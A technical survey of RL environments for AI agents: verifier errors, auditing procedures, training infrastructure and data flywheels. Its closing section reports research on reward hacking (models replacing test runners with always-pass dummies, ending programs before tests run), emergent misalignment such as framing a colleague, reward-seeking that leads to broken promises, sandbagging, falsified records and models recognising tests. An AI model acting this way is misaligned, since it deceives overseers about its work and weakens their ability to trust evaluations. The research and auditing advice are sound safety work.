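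The faults were concentrated in tasks that seemed too hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, a check rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. After the researchers added one missing sentence to an issue, the model went from solving that task in none of eight tries to solving it in seven.

They then trained the model with GRPO on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited ones of similar difficulty. The audited set raised the score by 2.4 points more on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points more on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three seeds. Replacing the tasks the model never solved with others from the original pool did not produce this gain, as GRPO gets almost no training signal from those tasks. The faulty tasks that harm training are the ones the model sometimes solves, because their verifiers accept some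 correct fixes and reject others. A fifth of the groups with mixed rewards came from these tasks, and a pass-rate filter doesn't remove them.

Correcting false positives, by contrast, did not detectably change the held-out scores. About a quarter of the patches that passed the tests on the audited tasks were wrong. New tests caught a quarter of the wrong patches, and the training reward on those tasks fell by 13 points.

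Liu and colleagues got a different result. An agent wrote plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks, and on 5,351 of them (30%) such a patch received full reward. Strengthening the tests for such tasks improved the held-out score, even though the training reward fell. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that this comparison used single runs, so part of the gain could be chance. Their own tests may also have caught too few of the wrong patches to matter.

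In both papers, the training reward fell when the tests improved, so a developer who judged an environment by its reward curve would have kept the worse tests. The gains from audited tasks are real but small. The agents did not collapse as the arithmetic models did. Wrong patches to real projects are probably more like the MBPP bugs than a magic word, although a few of the patches Rajan found deliberately exploited the tests.

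### RIVER and the case for fewer environments

Yao and colleagues used their method, RIVER, to discard most of TMax, a set of about 14,400 generated command-line environments. GPT-5.4 read each instruction, verifier and container definition without running anything, then marked the environment as clean or labeled it with one of seven faults, such as a weak verifier, a missing file or a leaked answer. Only 35.8% were clean. The most common fault, at 40.4%, was a verifier that would accept unfinished work.

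In one faulty environment, the agent had to recreate a program that compares software versions. The reference program was broken and reported success for every input. The agent noticed, wrote a program that always reports success, and received full reward. In another, the agent followed the given formula and got 0.664799, but the verifier expected 0.664815 and gave it no reward.

To check the labels, a second model judged 120 environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but on only six of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean. RIVER's filter is therefore better at finding bad environments than at certifying good ones, and the true share of clean environments may be well below 35.8%.

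The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 two tries at each remaining task and dropped the tasks it failed both times. This left about 3,500 environments, fewer than 30% of the original set. They trained four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on this smaller set and compared the gains with those TMax's developers had reported for the full set. On average, the gain from RL on the smaller set was 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

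A test with an 8-billion-parameter model comes closer to isolating the effect of the filter. After SFT, the model averaged 12.5 on four command-line benchmarks. RL on 3,500 environments picked at random from TMax raised this to 17.7, compared with 19.4 for RIVER. Most of the gain therefore came without filtering. The remaining 1.7 points may not all come from better verifiers, because the second filter also removed tasks that were too hard, and RIVER adds a small penalty for repeating the same command.

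To explain the result, Yao and colleagues argue that a model learns individual skills, such as running a test suite, mainly before RL. They say RL then shapes general habits, such as inspecting files before changing them and abandoning a failed approach. If these habits carry over between subjects, the agent doesn't need an environment for every subject. Verifiers still have to reward the right habits, because bad ones would carry over too.

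The researchers offer three pieces of evidence. Skills that appeared together in the model's attempts before RL mostly still appeared together afterwards (a correlation of 0.83), but the combination used for a given task changed a great deal (0.27). Habits also predicted success much better than skills did. Finally, when the researchers trained the model on only two of eight subject areas, with about 800 environments, it solved 49.2% of held-out tasks across all eight, compared with 32.3% before RL and 53.9% after training on all eight.

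The last result is good evidence that variety matters less than one might expect, at least within one generator's tasks. The evidence about habits is weaker because it is correlational. Checking the work before finishing was the best single predictor of success, but rewarding it directly brought no improvement. None of the three results tests verifier quality itself. The comparison by Zhang, Xu and colleagues tests it better because their two sets were the same size and similarly difficult, and it found a smaller advantage.

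### How to audit a verifier

A developer can find many of these errors before training. The following procedure combines the checks that worked in these studies, with the mug order as the example:

1. **Run an agent that does nothing.** It should receive no reward. An agent that only announces "I have placed your order" should get none either.
2. **Submit solutions known to be wrong.** One example is an order sent to the old address. A second model can write more, but someone has to confirm that they are wrong. When Rajan's attacker could not see the real fix, 31% of its supposedly wrong patches that passed turned out to be that fix.
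3. **Submit correct solutions that differ from each other.** They might differ in the order of the steps or the wording of the reply. If the verifier rejects one of these, either the verifier is too strict or the instruction leaves out a requirement.
4. **Fuzz the verifier.** A program makes many small changes to a correct result and checks that the verifier rejects each harmful one. For the mug, it could take the database after a correct purchase and alter one value at a time.
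5. **Read high-scoring attempts during training.** Start with tasks on which the reward rose suddenly or the attempts became unusually short.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, shows what fuzzing can find. Ray wrote a deliberately careless verifier for tool calls, tested it on 500 wrong calls, and added one check at a time:

| Checks in the verifier | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
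| Required fields are present | 87.4% |
| Also the name of the tool | 74.8% |
| Also the values of the arguments | 37.4% |
| Also no extra fields | 24.8% |
| Also no duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| Also nothing before or after the call | 0% |

Checking the argument values helped most. Because Ray designed both the flaws and the wrong calls, the percentages don't show how common such flaws are. In 98 of 100 trials, a simple search that saw only the rewards needed at most two tries to find a wrong call that the careless verifier accepted. Ray also warns that a stricter verifier may reject valid answers in other formats.

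Fuzzing and attacks find different errors. Rajan fuzzed the verifiers of 40 scientific tasks by altering the reference results, for instance by scaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five of the verifiers accepted clearly wrong results, and none of the attacking models had found a way past those five.

The fifth step has to continue throughout training because the verifier's error rates change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The sample also has to be large enough. If a person reads 60 failed attempts and the verifier rejected all of them, the true false-positive rate could still be about 5%. In the worked case, that rate was enough to make half of the rewarded attempts failures.

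These checks cost little compared with training. Rajan spent about $14 on model calls to attack 49 SWE-bench tasks in three runs and check the results, or roughly 30 cents per task. Erdil and colleagues estimate that training on one task costs $2,400.

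## Running the training and reusing the agent's attempts

Even a carefully checked task can teach an agent the wrong lesson if the training run is faulty, for example if it counts a server crash as the agent's failure. Agent World Model is a good example to study because Wang and colleagues describe their settings in detail. Their computing budget limited training to 3,315 tasks from 526 of their 1,000 environments.

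### One training step

Each training step uses 64 tasks, and the policy attempts each task 16 times, so 1,024 environments run at once. An attempt can last up to 20 turns. A full run of 96 steps includes 98,304 attempts and uses each task in about two steps.

Suppose one of the 64 tasks is to buy the red mug, and its 16 attempts end as follows. The advantages come from the GRPO formula, assuming that a malformed call gives the whole attempt a score of −1.

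| Outcome | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 3 | 1 | +1.79 |
| Partly completed | 2 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Failed | 10 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Malformed call, stopped at once | 1 | −1 | −2.36 |

The malformed call gets more weight than any of the purchases. If it had scored 0 like the other failures, each success would have had an advantage of +2.07 and each failure −0.52. The penalty therefore shifts some weight away from the purchase, though this matters less once malformed calls become rare.

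On tasks that the agent never completes, the penalty for malformed calls may be the only thing it can learn from. If 15 attempts fail with well-formed calls and a sixteenth fails with a malformed one, each of the 15 gets an advantage of +0.26 just for being well formed. Depending on the model, 24% to 28% of the tasks were never solved during training.

The format rules could also explain why training seems to have made the 8B model worse at recognising that no tool fits. The agent has to list the available tools first, and if it continues after that, it has to make at least one successful call to one of them. An agent that lists the tools, finds none that suits the request and says so breaks the second rule and gets a reward of −1. The training tasks never require a refusal, so nothing offsets this penalty. EnvScaler's 8B agent scored 90.3% on the same part of BFCLv3, against 70.8% for Agent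 World Model's, but it got only about a third of the ordinary single-turn calls right, so its higher score may reflect difficulty making valid calls at all.

Rewards for efficiency need similar care. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes an agent for planning tasks on mobile phones, built by Alibaba's MAI team. Once all the attempts in a group succeed, they differ only in length, and dividing by the standard deviation inflates a tiny penalty for length just as it does a small partial reward. The team therefore applies the penalty only to groups with a high success rate, and sets a minimum for the divisor:

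$$\sigma_{\min} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here *p* is the success rate at which the penalty starts. If *p* were 80%, the divisor would be at least 0.4. With this rule, the model wrote 32.5% fewer tokens than with ordinary RL, at about the same accuracy on the training tasks. Without this minimum divisor, the model wrote even less, but its accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

### Training on a shortened history

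Long attempts fill up a model's context, so the software that runs an agent often drops older turns. Wang and colleagues do the same in training, where the model sees only its instructions, the user's request, the list of tools and the three most recent turns. An agent that looked up a customer's addresses at turn 2 can no longer see them at turn 6. It has to look them up again unless it repeated the address number in a more recent turn.

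To train this way, they split an attempt of ten turns into ten examples and train only on the newest turn of each. This takes ten passes through the model instead of one. They tested the choice on the 4B model (scores in percent):

| History in training | History in testing | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | | 54.92 | 15.83 | 6.15 |
| Shortened | Shortened | 64.50 | 22.57 | 6.70 |
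| Shortened | Full | 61.85 | 9.35 | 5.03 |
| Full | Full | 55.35 | 15.92 | 6.15 |
| Full | Shortened | 56.80 | 16.10 | 6.15 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the history should be managed the same way in training as in real use. This is clearly right for the model trained on shortened histories, whose τ²-bench score falls by more than half when it gets the full history. But the model trained on full histories scores no lower when its history is cut, so a mismatch between training and use can't have limited its score.

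More surprisingly, training on full histories barely improved on the untrained model. Nearly all of the 4B model's gain, which looked like a benefit of the generated environments, therefore also depends on how much of the history was included in training. It is unknown whether this holds for the larger models, and the test doesn't explain why full histories helped so little.

### Keeping the environments running

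Giving each attempt a private copy is easy when the environment is a small database file, but desktop agents each need a whole virtual machine. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs more than 2,000 virtual machines at once. Each machine starts from a read-only disk image and writes its changes to a temporary layer, so it can be reset by discarding that layer. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a ByteDance platform that has several thousand machines and allocates each one for a limited time. If an attempt hangs, the platform takes the machine back when the time is up.

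Slow attempts are a bigger problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 8.5 turns on average to attempt Agent World Model's tasks, but many attempts ran to the limit of 20. At that average, the environments would be in use only about 43% of the time if all the attempts started together, every turn took equally long, and the update waited for the last attempt to finish. ByteDance instead updates the model on finished attempts while the slow ones continue. Some of the slow attempts then come from an older version of the policy, so the data are no longer strictly on-policy. ByteDance also trains with a form of PPO, which suits this arrangement because it doesn't need an average over a whole group of finished attempts.

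With so many machines, some will fail. Wang and colleagues stop an attempt when the server returns an error and give it a reward of 0, the same as for an ordinary failure. Suppose the agent buys the mug correctly in 15 attempts and the server times out in the sixteenth. GRPO gives the interrupted attempt an advantage of −3.87, although the agent did nothing wrong. This penalty is larger when the agent succeeds in more of its other attempts.

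Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that when Sergio Paniego was training a model to paint watercolours with code, timeouts and unavailable scorers returned a 0, as if the painting were bad. Paniego changed the code to return no score in those cases and left those attempts out of the group. In the mug example, that would leave 15 equal rewards and no update.

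Leaving out every crashed attempt makes crashing better than failing for an agent that can cause a crash. Wang and colleagues trace most of their environment errors to particular things the agent did. It seems safer to leave out only attempts that hit faults the agent could not have caused, such as a scorer that was offline.

### What OpenEnv standardises

OpenEnv is an open-source interface between environments and training software. It defines three main calls. `reset()` starts an attempt, `step()` carries out one action, and `state()` returns information about the current state. In the mug shop, `reset()` would put five red mugs back in stock. `step()` would send the agent's order to the shop and return the reply, the reward and whether the attempt is over.

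A training library that supports these calls can run any environment that offers them. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a GRPO trainer that generates the model's text, finds the tool calls in it, runs them in the environment and feeds the results back to the model, so the developer doesn't have to write that loop. Some environments also offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol. The training software then controls when an attempt starts, while the agent sees only the task's tools.

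Some of the companies behind the interface sell environments. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), the committee that coordinates it includes Mercor and Fleet AI alongside Nvidia, Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face. A seller can reach more customers if its environments work with everybody's training software.

OpenEnv leaves the content of the environment to its author, including what the tools do and how the verifier scores. An environment can therefore follow the interface and still contain errors, such as a shop that accepts orders for −3 mugs. Tasks that use the same calls can also differ widely in difficulty. In Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave a calendar's exact identifier, and about 40% when it only described the calendar in words.

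### Sorting attempts by quality

A training run produces tens of thousands of recorded attempts, which the laboratory can use to prepare the next run. In UI-TARS-2's flywheel, a validation function sends the good attempts to supervised fine-tuning and the rest to continual pre-training, where agent recordings are only a small part of the data.

Some of the new recordings come from people working with the model, so the loop also brings in human skill. The finished model scored 47.5% on OSWorld and 73.3% on AndroidWorld, clearly better than its predecessor. But it also had new RL methods, new environments and more human recordings, so comparing the two models can't show how much the flywheel contributed.

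### Growing harder tasks from solved ones

In *Agentic Qwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) feed tasks back into training instead of recordings of the agent's attempts. They start with tasks from their earlier system, SynthAgent, most of which have a single correct path, such as finding a flight, booking it and confirming. After each round of RL, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, reads the agent's attempts and adds branches to the tasks, such as looking for a train if the flight is sold out.

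The larger model then turns each branch into a new task by changing the starting state, the customer's request and the agent's instructions so that only that branch is correct. The simulated customer may push the agent towards a wrong branch. In one example, a coach asks the agent to nominate a student for a sports team and says the academic office has confirmed the student is eligible. The student's grades in the database are too low, so the agent must refuse the nomination but still carry out the coach's other request.

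A new task enters the training set only if Qwen3-235B can solve it and its solution follows the intended branch. A second loop produces mathematics problems. The larger model rewrites problems that the agent got wrong and keeps a rewritten problem if its own three answers to it agree.

Scores rose over three rounds, for both an 8B and a 30B model. To see what the rounds added, the final 8B model can be compared with the one that Lyu and colleagues trained on SynthAgent's tasks alone. Both started from Qwen3-8B, and the two papers report nearly the same scores for the untrained model. The figures are percentages:

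| Model | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom | τ²-bench retail | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 14.5 | 7.9 | 31.6 | 28.1 |
| Trained on SynthAgent's tasks | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |
| After the flywheel (AgenticQwen-8B) | 40.5 | 53.5 | 60.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first batch of generated tasks. The flywheel added about 8 points to the τ²-bench average, mostly in telecom, and less than 2 points on BFCL. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since AgenticQwen used about 100,000 training examples and SynthAgent about 19,000. However, Lyu and colleagues found that adding more tasks of the old kind brought little improvement.

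They stopped after three rounds because the scores were approaching those of Qwen3-235B. A limit near that level makes sense, since the filter removes any task that Qwen3-235B can't solve. The same model also simulates the customer and the tools and judges the result, so a mistake it makes consistently could go unnoticed.

### Rescuing failed attempts

CUA-Master uses tutorial videos as an outside source of tasks. A strong model finds videos for more than 650 programs, extracts the tasks they demonstrate and breaks them into reusable operations, each with its own conditions and verifier. The model can then combine these operations into one long task, for example 40 operations across three programs.

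Hardly any agent completes such a task in one go, and starting again from the beginning wastes all the steps that went well. Yu and colleagues save snapshots of the virtual machine along the way. When an attempt fails, the strong model finds the first step that went wrong and describes the problem without giving the solution. The system restores the last good snapshot and the agent continues from there. With the same number of retries allowed, the success rates were:

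| Operations | Programs | Restart from the beginning | Return to a snapshot, with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 74.0% | 95.4% |
| 20 | 1 | 31.5% | 83.7% |
| 40 | 3 | 14.6% | 49.8% |
| 50 | 8 | 0.0% | 18.7% |

The jump from 14.6% to 49.8% reflects how many more usable recordings the system gets from the same number of retries, not an improvement in the agent, and the hints may be responsible for part of it. The system also cuts failed steps out of the recording, so a model trained to imitate the recording gets no examples of correcting a mistake. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* leaves the wrong step in the recording, excludes it from what the model learns to imitate, and trains on the recovery that follows.

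After each round of SFT, Yu and colleagues looked at which programs and kinds of task still caused failures and collected more data for those. The three rounds added 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. In each round, they retrained the original Qwen3.5-27B on everything collected so far. A final stage of RL used about 12,000 tasks.

The model's scores rose each round on all four main benchmarks, from 54.6% to 80.2% overall on OSWorld-Verified and from 13.5 to 43.9 on WeaveBench, which mixes screen and command-line work. Each round also used more training data than the last, so the rising scores don't show whether targeting the model's weaknesses helped more than adding the same number of randomly chosen tasks would have.

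### Diagnosing failures before writing more tasks

Alibaba's MAI team puts the most effort into deciding what to generate next. Language models read the agent's attempts and sort the failures by cause, such as choosing the wrong tool, losing track of the state or stopping too early. The system then increases the share of tasks that the agent solves only sometimes and reduces the share it has mastered, keeping a few of those to prevent forgetting. If the pool has too few tasks that target a weakness, the system writes new ones.

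Automatic checks filter out broken records, which the team keeps separate from real failures, and people review the unclear cases. A person also has to approve each new version of the dataset. The team uses a separate set of development tasks to find where the agent is weak, but doesn't train on those tasks or the attempts at them.

On MobilePA-Bench, a test of phone tasks, training raised the 27B model's score from 67.2% to 71.9%. Adding the team's harness, the software that gives the model memory, instructions and feedback, raised the score to 77.1% without changing the model. The harness therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the total gain. The 4.7-point gain from training was the combined effect of the data loop, SFT and the new reward rule.

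The team also ran a loop in which RL improves the model and a language model then rewrites the harness's instructions to address the remaining failures. Four rounds raised the score on an internal test from 82.7% to 88.5%, compared with 84.2% for the original model with a harness. On MCPMark, a general test of tool use, three rounds raised the score from 38.0% to 47.0%, compared with 42.3% for the original model with a harness. The loop improved scores more than the harness alone, but it also included several extra rounds of RL. A run with the same amount of RL and an unchanged harness would show whether rewriting the instructions helped.

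### How much comes from the teacher

A training loop can improve a model by finding the right things to practise or by supplying new knowledge from a stronger model. Yu and colleagues tested the second possibility by changing the teacher, the model that reads the videos, writes the tasks and gives the hints. Stronger teachers led to larger gains in every round. The model in training still improved when it acted as its own teacher, but only to a limited extent. Much of the apparent self-improvement in the SFT rounds therefore depends on the teacher.

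In the RL stage of CUA-Master, by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts and the verifier's scores. This stage added roughly 15 points on each of the two harder benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam, though the final score on Agents' Last Exam was only 25.0%. The teacher still wrote the tasks and verifiers, but it didn't show the model how to solve the tasks. AgenticQwen also learns by RL, so its gains don't come from imitation either, although its teacher chooses its training tasks. UI-TARS-2 depends least on a stronger model because it generates its own attempts, but its human annotators play a role similar to a teacher's.

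The fairest test would compare new tasks chosen from the model's failures with new tasks chosen at random, keeping the teacher and the number of tasks the same. Lv and colleagues came fairly close to this test with ScaleCUA, where feedback from the model's own attempts probably contributed at most 4.1 points on OSWorld. More rounds would not necessarily add to that, because repeatedly training a model on its own attempts can make those attempts less varied.

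## Cheating, recognising the test and pursuing reward

A flawed verifier can teach an agent bad lessons, some more general than others. In the mug shop, the agent could learn a trick specific to that environment, such as sending every order to the old address because the verifier never checks the address. It could also learn a habit of looking for tricks, for example by searching any new environment for its test files before starting work. Most generally, it could learn to work out what the verifier probably rewards and do that, whatever the customer wants. Researchers call the use of tricks *reward hacking* and the tendency to pursue what the verifier rewards *reward-seeking*.

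Fixing a verifier stops a particular trick from working, but an agent that has learned to look for tricks will keep looking in the next environment. Reward-seeking is harder to notice, because an agent that only wants to satisfy the verifier still does the task correctly when the verifier is correct. Cheating doesn't prove reward-seeking either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that marks every difficult test as "skip", which it could do by rote without any notion of a verifier.

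Researchers move an agent to environments where its old tricks don't work to find out whether it has learned a general habit of cheating or only those particular tricks. They test for reward-seeking by changing what the agent believes about the verifier and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

### A toolkit of tricks

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on coding environments with many different flaws. They built one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them. When a task asked for a compression program, for instance, a model could save the data uncompressed in a separate file and return a short string in its place. Both models still found a trick that worked on almost all of the tasks. They replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that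 always reported success.

After training, both models cheated more often on held-out tests, including a chess game against a strong program. They also found new ways to cheat. In a task about speeding up a calculation, the model mostly did the long calculations in advance and reused the results during the timed run, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov had expected it to use more processors than it was allowed.

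But the models rarely searched hard for exploits. In a maze environment, they found and exploited the file containing the reward function the few times they looked, but they usually didn't look. Elsewhere, they often tried the first trick they thought of and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a general drive to find reward. A longer training run might have produced such a drive, and a small penalty on long attempts may have discouraged searching.

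Some models never start cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes RL experiments, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that failed to produce reward hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, by contrast, put models into four games with loopholes and found that they often learned to exploit them without being told to. RL can reinforce a trick only after the model has happened to try it.

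### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025), tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers used coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Claude reportedly seldom found exploits unaided, so they told the models about three in advance, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents describing the exploits. One exploit ended the program before the tests could run.

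The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on all the study's tests of other behaviour, for example by cooperating with malicious users. Some of this misbehaviour would have weakened human oversight.

Three remedies worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, giving the model safety training in more varied situations, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn that it is the kind of model that does bad things, and permission gives it less reason to draw that conclusion.

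In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models and the same three tricks, and found much less spread. In the worst-affected run, the model's combined misbehaviour score was about 15%. Much of this came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so 71% of the time.

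| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Production coding environments | Programming contest problems | Varied coding environments |
| How the models learned the tricks | Documents or prompt | Documents or prompt | By trial and error |
| Wider misbehaviour | Strong on all tests | Uneven, mostly on two tests | Almost none |

The invented documents may be part of the explanation. The documents raised the misbehaviour score before any RL in two of the four models that Golechha and colleagues trained, though Anthropic saw no such effect. Yudelson and Ivanov, who used no documents, suspect that training on text about reward hacking leads a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character. Their models could misbehave more widely, since both did so after SFT on insecure code.

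The number of tricks could matter too, but the two teams expect opposite effects. Golechha and colleagues think that many different tricks would force a model to learn a general tendency, which would then spread further. Yudelson and Ivanov think a model with one or two tricks might come to see itself as a cheat, while a model with many would learn them as separate skills. Their result fits this explanation, but they doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's. The three studies show that cheating can spread once a model learns it, but doesn't always.

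### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers, according to which the verifier rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. The measure is

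$$\text{gap} = R(V_f, U_{\neg f}) - R(V_{\neg f}, U_f)$$

where *R* is the share of programs that use feature *f*, here the list comprehension. In the first term, the verifier (*V*) favours the feature and users (*U*) favour its opposite, and in the second term it is the other way round. The gap is positive if the model sides with the verifier, negative if it sides with users, and zero if it ignores both.

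The documents have to describe a conflict between what the verifier favours and what someone else wants. If they mentioned only the verifier, a helpful model might assume that users wanted the same thing and change its code to please them. Putting the conflict in the prompt also works badly, because a model may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised it and sided with the user.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the verifier, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the verifier.

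They then examined four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its RL, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the verifier as training went on. Its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on agentic programming exercises, which are closer to what tool-using agents do.

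A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. One copy believed that the verifier rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Verifier rewards finishing | Verifier rewards honesty | Gap |
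|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the verifier rewarded finishing, so the documents didn't create the dishonesty. The late version kept its promise mainly when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

Training models to cheat also increased reward-seeking. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account on OpenAI's blog, the safety group Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat. The average gap in favour of the verifier rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. This suggests that cheating can teach a model something more general than the toolkit Yudelson and Ivanov describe. But the team measured the gap on short Python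 tasks, and Yudelson and Ivanov also found the most carry-over in coding.

The o3 result may not hold for every model. The blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). OpenAI probably trained o3 with far more RL, which could explain the difference.

### Variety can favour general strategies

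Training in many different environments is usually recommended to stop an agent from relying on the quirks of a few, but it may also encourage the agent to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

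Adding environments to a training run favours strategies that work in all of them over tricks that work in only one. If 10,000 attempts are split evenly across ten environments, a trick that works in one environment can earn reward in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it can earn reward in only ten. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking can take over even if it is rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. A commenter on *Physics of RL* says this happens only if reward-seeking transfers between environments more easily than the model can learn the local skills.

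Useful skills can meet that condition too. Arithmetic works in many environments, and so does inspecting files before changing them, a habit that Yao and colleagues saw carry over between subjects. Which general strategy RL strengthens may depend on the starting model. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such a "rich-get-richer" effect. In varied training, an agent that already tends to check its work might become more careful, while one that already thinks about its verifier might do so more often.

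Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several RL pipelines and models, which supports its account of how traits spread. The claim that variety produces reward-seeking in large commercial models is still a prediction. Højmark and colleagues followed a single training run, so they can't separate the effect of variety from that of more training. Yudelson and Ivanov's varied environments produced no general drive, which is mild evidence against the prediction, at least for short runs.

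Training on more varied tasks is also unlikely to remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it. Developers can normally correct a wrong goal by adding tasks on which that goal earns less reward than the right one. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail for reward-seeking, because an agent that correctly predicts what the verifier will reward scores well on any added task, and scores better than an honest agent where the verifier is wrong.

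None of this is a good reason to train in only a few environments, where tricks that work in just one environment have the most opportunities to earn reward. But it does make verifier errors more serious in a large, varied collection, because an agent that looks for them can exploit them in many environments.

### Agents that recognise the test

OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that o3 increasingly reasoned about being tested during RL training. The share of attempts in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6% on tests of honesty and safety, although its training at that stage included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

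A broader kind of reasoning, about how someone might score or monitor the attempt, increased on both types of test. OpenAI calls this *metagaming*, a gaming term for using knowledge from outside the game to choose moves. Metagaming became more common even on a test where the total length of the reasoning hardly changed.

Recognising a test can change what the model does. OpenAI found that o3's remarks about being tested causally affected how often it misbehaved. Golechha and colleagues found that, for a model that had learned to cheat, being told it was under evaluation reduced misbehaviour more than being told to act ethically. They tested only two models on small samples, so their evidence is weaker.

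A model can also take the verifier into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of the verifier in about 5% of sampled RL attempts, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned scoring. Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this model's internal representation of the verifier, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

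OpenAI compared the late version of o3 with the released model, which had also gone through safety training. The figures are percentages of attempts:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
| Deliberately doing badly on questions | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
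| Coding task that can't be completed | 62.1 | 58.3 | Not given | Not given |

The apparent success in the first row could mean that the model learned to act honestly for good reasons, or only that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the verifier. OpenAI can't yet tell which. In the second row, metagaming and misbehaviour both increased after safety training.

In ordinary use, metagaming appears to be rare. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its own staff and its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. But generated environments probably give an agent more signs that it isn't dealing with a real business, such as a shop with two mugs and one customer, or a bank full of placeholder text.

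### What the remedies cost

Fixing the verifier has the best support, since preventing the cheating was one of the remedies that worked in Anthropic's study, but it can take several attempts. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. The agent manufactured alarming findings when they rewarded it for those, and announced conclusions it hadn't established when they rewarded it for identifying a behaviour they had planted.

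Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The trained agent scored 72.7 for audit quality, and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. To keep false alarms rare, Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to find.

It is unclear whether removing only the obvious exploits is enough. EleutherAI plans to test this, along with "canaries", easily exploited tasks placed in a test set to reveal when a model has started to cheat. Even a perfect verifier would not remove reward-seeking, because it would give a reward-seeking agent the same score as one that aims to help the user.

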